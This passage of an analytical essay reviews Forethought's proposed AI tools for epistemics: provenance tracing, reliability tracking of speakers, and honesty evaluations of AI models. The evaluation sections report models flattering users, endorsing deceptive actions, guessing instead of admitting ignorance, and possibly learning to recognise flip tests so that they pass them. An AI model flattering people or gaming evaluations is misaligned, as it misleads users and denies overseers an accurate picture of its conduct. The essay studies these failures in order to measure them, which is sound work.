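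Next, the system would estimate how much to trust each claim based on the quality of the sources below it in the tree, adjusting for conflicts of interest. Forethought gives no formula, but the tree allows some useful corrections. Three articles that all depend on one survey should count as one piece of evidence. If a think tank cites a newspaper, the newspaper cites a blog and the blog cites the think tank, the system can flag that the citations form a circle and never reach any data.

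A public repository would store the results, keep old versions, and let people endorse or dispute individual links. Readers could open the full tree or a one-screen summary of why a claim seems reliable or contested. Developers could build other tools on the same records.

AI answers are hard for this design to handle because it may be impossible to tell where a model got a statement. Forethought would treat answers without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to supply sources. But supplying sources is not enough. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and others found in 2025 that 50% to 90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. It also reports van Dort and Heuss's (2026) finding that whether a model attaches a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited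 passage.

### How errors build up along a chain

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to provenance tracing but warns that errors could accumulate. If a system judges each link correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every link right in 77% of five-link chains and 60% of ten-link chains. The published F1 scores don't convert directly into accuracy, but they make 95% look optimistic for difficult material. At 85%, the figures fall to 44% and 20%.

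Errors at different links probably aren't independent, because a model that tends to miss overstated certainty will miss it repeatedly. At the same average accuracy, this leaves more chains entirely correct than independent errors would, but asking the same model to check again won't help much. Showing the passage behind each link seems a better safeguard, because a person can then correct one link and the repository can keep the correction for everyone.

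Citation chains are also prone to error. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 25% of citations in the scientific literature contain inaccuracies. If 25% do, and the errors are independent, only 24% of five-link chains are accurate at every link. Even an imperfect tracer could therefore find many errors.

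The prototype LAGMiD is one of the few to check beyond the cited paper, though it goes only one step further, to that paper's own sources. In one comparison, the extra step took about ten times as long and raised a language model's F1 only from 0.81 to 0.83 on one set of citations and from 0.77 to 0.79 on another. LAGMiD's developers then trained a much smaller model to imitate the results, which made checking about 100 times faster than the full tracing. The combined system scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on three datasets. There is no comparable test on chains of five or ten links, or on chains that run through news and social media, where people often don't cite anything.

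### Where to start, and who decides what to trust

Forethought thinks provenance tracing would be hard to start small because it has many interacting parts, and a provenance tree with most of its branches missing is of little use. Without users, the builders would get little feedback on which design choices were good. Forethought suggests starting with parts that are useful alone, such as a program that splits text into tagged claims, a repository covering one large collection like Wikipedia, or a method of summarising trustworthiness that experts can compare with their own judgement. Early customers might be scientists, or companies that need well-sourced material for their AI systems.

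Judgements of credibility are a further problem, because people disagree about them far more than about who cited whom. Oly Sourbut, one of the article's three authors, and Ben Goldhaber, a colleague at the Future of Life Foundation, address this problem in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*. They describe a "full epistemic stack", a set of shared layers that other tools could use. The bottom layer records observations and who made them. Above that, the stack records how each claim follows from evidence and which objections and rival positions people have raised. Judgements of trust come last, in whatever application the reader is using.

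Forethought's version attaches reliability scores to the links themselves, though it allows some customisation. In the stack, a doctor's app could give most weight to clinical trials and a historian's to documents from the period, while both use the same map. People who wouldn't accept each other's ratings might still agree on what the positions are and what each is based on. Goldhaber and Sourbut also argue that most readers don't need to check anything, as long as everyone knows that other people's AI assistants can check it.

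This flexibility could weaken the case that these tools would make society more honest. That case depends on liars expecting a penalty, and if every audience can choose its own standard of trust, a lying politician's supporters can choose one that lets them keep their trust. Goldhaber and Sourbut accept that even a cult could probably build its own version of the stack. A shared record would at least make it awkward to deny that a source contains a particular statement.

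### Whether speakers would switch to subtler language

Forethought answers the objection that speakers will adapt by arguing that provenance is hard to fake and that removing overt rhetoric is already a gain. The second point looks weak for now. If models mostly react to surface cues, as in Fettach and De Bie's test, a manipulative writer can avoid the highlights by changing a few words. The version of the tool for writers would even help, because the writer could revise a draft until nothing was highlighted. It's also unclear how much the words matter. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), replacing emotive words in partisan news with milder ones had no detectable effect on how conservative readers perceived it, presumably because the argument stayed the same. That experiment measured whether readers were receptive to the other side's news, not whether it misled them, so it is only indirect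 evidence.

The point about provenance is stronger, because it is harder for a columnist to produce a study that supports the column's claim than to drop the word "proves". AI makes fake studies and websites easier to produce, so the tracer would have to check who collected the data and whether anyone else can confirm it. A writer could more easily avoid scrutiny by citing nothing and saying nothing definite, which is roughly what the fact-checked Italian politicians did. Provenance tracing would discourage this only if it displayed a missing source as prominently as a bad one.

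## Rating speakers and AI models: reliability tracking and epistemic virtue evals

Readers often have to decide whether to believe a claim before anyone has checked it, so it helps to know how often its source has been right. Two of the tools Forethought proposes are meant to help readers judge sources: reliability tracking for people and organisations, and epistemic virtue evals for AI models.

### From old statements to a score

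The reliability tracker would be a browser widget. Behind it, a system would collect a speaker's public statements, sample the claims in them, date each claim, and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. It would compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with what happened, and promises with what the speaker delivered and when. It would rate each kind of claim separately and look for patterns, such as a chief executive who is reliable about products but always too optimistic about dates. Readers could read the individual verdicts and change the scoring method.

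Sampling is important because fact-checkers like PolitiFact choose statements that seem worth checking, so a politician's PolitiFact record is a poor guide to how often the politician is wrong in general.

Suppose the system samples 50 checkable claims by an economic commentator and finds that 40 are right. The commentator's estimated accuracy is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Scores for single topics are much less certain. If ten of the claims are about energy and eight of those are right, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 250 claims about energy.

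The commentator also said that the economy would "struggle" this year, and growth then slowed without a recession. For vague claims, Forethought's best guess is a weighted average over the plausible readings. If the system gives 70% weight to "growth will slow" and 30% to "there will be a recession", the claim scores 0.7. This seems fair for one claim, but someone whose precise claims are right 60% of the time could raise their average by replacing them with vague ones that score 0.7. The tracker should probably show the share of vague claims separately, especially since the fact-checked Italian politicians' claims became harder to verify.

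Sources sometimes disagree about what is true. Six of the commentator's 40 claims scored as correct might depend on an estimate that many economists reject. Forethought suggests letting readers choose the sources they trust, marking such claims as controversial, or both. The commentator would get 80% with sources that accept the estimate, 68% with sources that reject it, and 77% if the system left the six claims out.

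Language models could help find the disputed claims. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts from 14 political science papers to compare 13 models with three trained coders and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that people also disagreed on. A claim on which several models disagree is therefore a good candidate for the "controversial" label.

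A rival commentator makes only safe claims, like predicting that the central bank will discuss interest rates at its next meeting, and scores 95%. To avoid rewarding this, Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims, and would publish leaderboards that combine reliability with novelty. It doesn't explain how to measure novelty. One option is to estimate what share of each commentator's claims informed people would have expected to be true. If that is 94% for the rival and 55% for the first commentator, the rival did one point better than expected and the first commentator did 25 points better.

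The commentator could also reach 95% by deleting eight of the ten wrong claims, which leaves 40 right out of 42. The tracker would therefore need its own archive, and Forethought wants it to record who deletes claims.

People with bad scores might sue. Forethought thinks it would help to publish the whole method and make clear that the score is only what the method produced. "40 of 50 sampled claims matched primary sources", with a link to all 50, is probably easier to defend than "unreliable". But the design also includes health warnings for unreliable speakers, which are closer to calling someone "unreliable".

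### Cost and accuracy

Forethought estimates that a track record would include hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, that checking each claim would take thousands of tokens, and that the total cost would be between cents and hundreds of dollars per person. The upper figure seems to depend on checking only a sample of the claims or using cheap models, because at Forethought's late-2025 prices for high-quality models, checking 10,000 claims with 5,000 output tokens per claim would cost $500 to $5,000.

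Real systems can be cheaper. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency AFP into instructions for AI models. A check cost about 0.4 cents with one of the two models they priced and 7 cents with the other, so checking the commentator's 50 claims would cost $0.22 or $3.52.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. When the system could search a fixed collection of documents, it agreed with professional fact-checkers on 69% to 77% of claims. On a different set of claims, with the open web to search, it agreed on only 47% to 63%. None of the models was among the best available in 2026, so these figures probably understate what is possible. Strictness also caused some mistakes. For example, the system did not accept that 52% of Nigerians lived in urban areas in 2020, because it found an estimate of 53.52% for 2022 but none for 2020.

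Errors like these make speakers look more alike than they are. If a checker is right about 77% of claims, whether the claims are true or false, the commentator's 80% shows up as about 66% and the rival's 95% as about 74%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 8. Checking more claims doesn't restore it, although a tracker could correct for this if its error rate were known. Chen and colleagues used four possible verdicts, so accuracy is probably higher when the only choices are right and wrong.

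*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2025) compared 15 models with PolitiFact on more than 6,000 claims. Standard models did badly on their own, with F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. When the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best reached 0.90. However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to match a claim to an existing answer. That would be useful for checking claims that politicians repeat, but not new ones. The models are also old by now, as the newest is from early 2025.

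### Trackers that already exist

Several people have built parts of Forethought's pipeline, but few have measured how well those parts work. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* is an exception. In it, Spicer tried to automate a review of three science-fiction writers' predictions that had taken people about eight weeks of work. The AI found 10 of the 14 predictions that human reviewers had found in one Isaac Asimov article, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as the reviewers did. It often combined predictions that people had listed separately, and the number of predictions that one of the two models found in the same text varied from 6 to 17. Spicer also argues against using an exact probability score for predictions like Asimov's.

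Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, had a model grade the commenters in 930 ten-year-old threads on the technology forum. This took about an hour and cost $58. He published a ranking of the most prescient commenters but did not compare the grades with human ones. His motivation, which is close to Forethought's, is that people behave as if nobody will ever go through their old comments, and that cheap AI may make that assumption wrong.

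The annual State of AI Report publishes a record of its own forecasts. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right forecasts get half credit, so one scoring decision changes the result by nine points. The people who write the report also choose and grade the forecasts, but they publish their reasons for each grade.

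The British fact-checking charity Full Fact runs a tracker of government pledges, which started with 43. Full Fact's *Our new Government Tracker is live* says the government often needs to be clearer about how it will measure delivery. According to JournalismAI's case study *Full Fact*, Google's Gemini suggests questions about what a pledge might mean to ordinary people, while ChatGPT searches for updates. The fact-checkers remain in charge. This is a modest use of AI, but it helps clarify vague pledges before anyone scores them.

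### How to test an AI model's honesty

AI models are in some ways easier to rate than people, because a tester can ask the same question thousands of times and change one detail. Forethought calls this a flip test. To test a model's loyalty to its developer, the tester could describe a company that left a bad result out of a safety report and ask the model how serious this is on a scale from 0 to 10. The company would be the model's developer in half the trials and a rival in the rest.

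Suppose the model gives its developer an average of 4.1 and the rival 5.6. The 1.5-point gap suggests loyalty, but real differences between the two companies might also justify it. To check, the tester can put the same questions to models from other developers. If those models also treat the first company more gently, by 0.6 points, loyalty might explain the remaining 0.9 or so.

A flattery test works the same way. The model marks the same essay twice, once when the user claims to have written it and once when the user says a disliked colleague did. If the mark changes, the model is responding to the user instead of the essay. A model can pass a flip test and still be wrong, for example by giving every essay seven out of ten.

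For calibration, Forethought suggests proper scoring rules, under which a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. A common one is the Brier score, which *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) uses to grade AI forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a model assigns an event a 70% probability and reports that figure, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% worsens it to 0.25. Knowing more also improves the score, so testers need to check calibration separately.

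"Pedantic mode" is for users who want extremely precise statements. To test it, a tool would list every claim a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer and check each one against sources. "Coffee drinkers live longer" would lose points because a reader could take it to mean that coffee prolongs life. "In this study, people who drank coffee had a lower death rate, but the study could not show that coffee was the reason" would score higher. Other tests would penalise hedging that obscures the model's position and check whether an answer covers enough for its purpose. Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another, since a pedantic answer can easily become long and unclear.

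Forethought thinks such tests could improve AI models in three ways. Developers find it easier to train for something they can measure. Public scores could also counteract a company's incentive to make its product engaging instead of helpful, or to manipulate users on behalf of advertisers. And users could choose the models that score best. Forethought expects that most people will never look at the scores, so it would write them up for journalists and other influential people.

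Developers may train their models to the test. A model could learn to recognise flip tests and treat both sides identically, without becoming fairer in ordinary conversations. Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time. That makes it harder to compare scores across years, and keeping new questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. Publishing the questions after each round would be a reasonable compromise.

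### What the tests have found

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, measures whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, which is one part of calibration. Its AA-Omniscience test counts how often a model guessed on the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm reported a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

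If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each answered 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly, Astra would give 236 wrong answers and Argon 16. But a model could score 0% by refusing to answer anything, so the rate is only meaningful alongside the share of questions the model answers correctly. The rate also doesn't measure whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. The study uses human answers as the standard, so it isn't a pure flip test.

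Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is closer to one. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and had a version of Claude judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The differences among the top scores are too small to matter much, and newer versions have replaced all five models.

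Combining several virtues in one score can mislead readers. When the research company Forum AI tested four major chatbots, 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Only about 36% contained a factual error. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, by one of the experts who worked with Forum AI, nevertheless describes the tools in its subtitle as "wrong 90% of the time". A public leaderboard would need to score each virtue separately to avoid this confusion.

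The closest thing to a test of pedantic mode is probably checking whether models' summaries stick to the source document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a Vectara leaderboard on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported claims at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026. Such checks don't cover statements that are true but easy to misread.

Clarity and manipulation also seem to lack a good standard test. In the August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposed asking people questions about a subject after they had discussed related topics with an AI. If they did worse than before the discussion, the AI might be systematically misleading them. This would be slower and more expensive than an automated test, but harder to game by changing a few words.

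Some evidence suggests that tests affect what developers do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that some of OpenAI's testers had felt something was off but that the company had no specific test for flattery before release, and said it would add one. This supports Forethought's point about measurement, although public embarrassment prompted the change rather than a leaderboard.

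Evidence that scores change what users choose is harder to find. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. If that is typical, a company whose model scores low on flattery could even lose customers, and public rankings would have to work mainly through journalists, business customers or the developers themselves.

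### Who checks the rater

A rating tool can do a lot of damage if people trust it too much. In two experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that people changed their minds about news headlines after an AI fact-check even when the check was wrong or inconclusive.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden discussed the longer-term problem in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026). They argue that these tools were limited mainly by the quality of AI models until recently, but are now more often limited because nobody has done the work to build them. As AI takes over that work, they say, the main limits will be shortages of computing power, people's trust, and ways to tell whether a tool is any good.

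Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations are more likely to have. Once AI can supply those, people who want to mislead could be at less of a disadvantage.

One of the two main risks Forethought identifies is trust lock-in, in which a tool that doesn't deserve trust keeps it because people already rely on it. For example, a mediocre reliability tracker that became popular first could protect its position by rating its competitors poorly. Waiting for a perfect version may not help, because another tool will then get the advantage of being first.

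The other risk is that tools steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. This is training to the test on a larger scale. If developers optimise a tool for answers that people find convincing, it may become more persuasive instead of more accurate. Using one AI to judge another doesn't remove the problem, since the judge's mistakes may carry over into the next system.

Mixing models from different companies may reduce some biases. For example, the hobby project truth-bot rates political claims by having Claude propose a verdict, Grok criticise it and GPT-5.5 settle disagreements. But the three models can still share a bias. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, the OpenAI models with web search tended to cite reliable but left-leaning sources, and other models that search the same web might do the same.

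Forethought's main remedy is to make the tools open and auditable, so that people who disagree about a verdict can see how the system reached it. In a small example of this, GauntletScore's developers traced each of 29,320 verdicts to the stage of the system that determined it. An independent group that can't afford to build its own tools could also test existing ones publicly. Full Fact is already working on a public, auditable test of leading AI models, described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

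Openness has limits. The code for X's community notes is public, but X's own accounts write most of the visible notes. Most readers will never inspect an audit trail, so they need to trust someone who does. In a 2024 essay, Finnveden suggests having institutions with different political affiliations check the same system. If a conservative group and a progressive group both audited the reliability tracker and found few errors, that would probably persuade more people than publishing the code would.

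A commenter on Forethought's April article objected that the article could make the problem look easier than it is, because its proposals would still leave a risk of catastrophic philosophical mistakes. The reply was that the proposals aim to improve the odds, not to guarantee success.

How much these tools help will depend on the subject. Forethought is less worried about forecasting tools, since anyone can eventually check their predictions against events. A reliability tracker could be checked the same way if it published verdicts on claims that official statistics will settle a few months later. There is no such check for questions like whether a digital mind is conscious, where a wrong answer could be just as satisfying as a right one.
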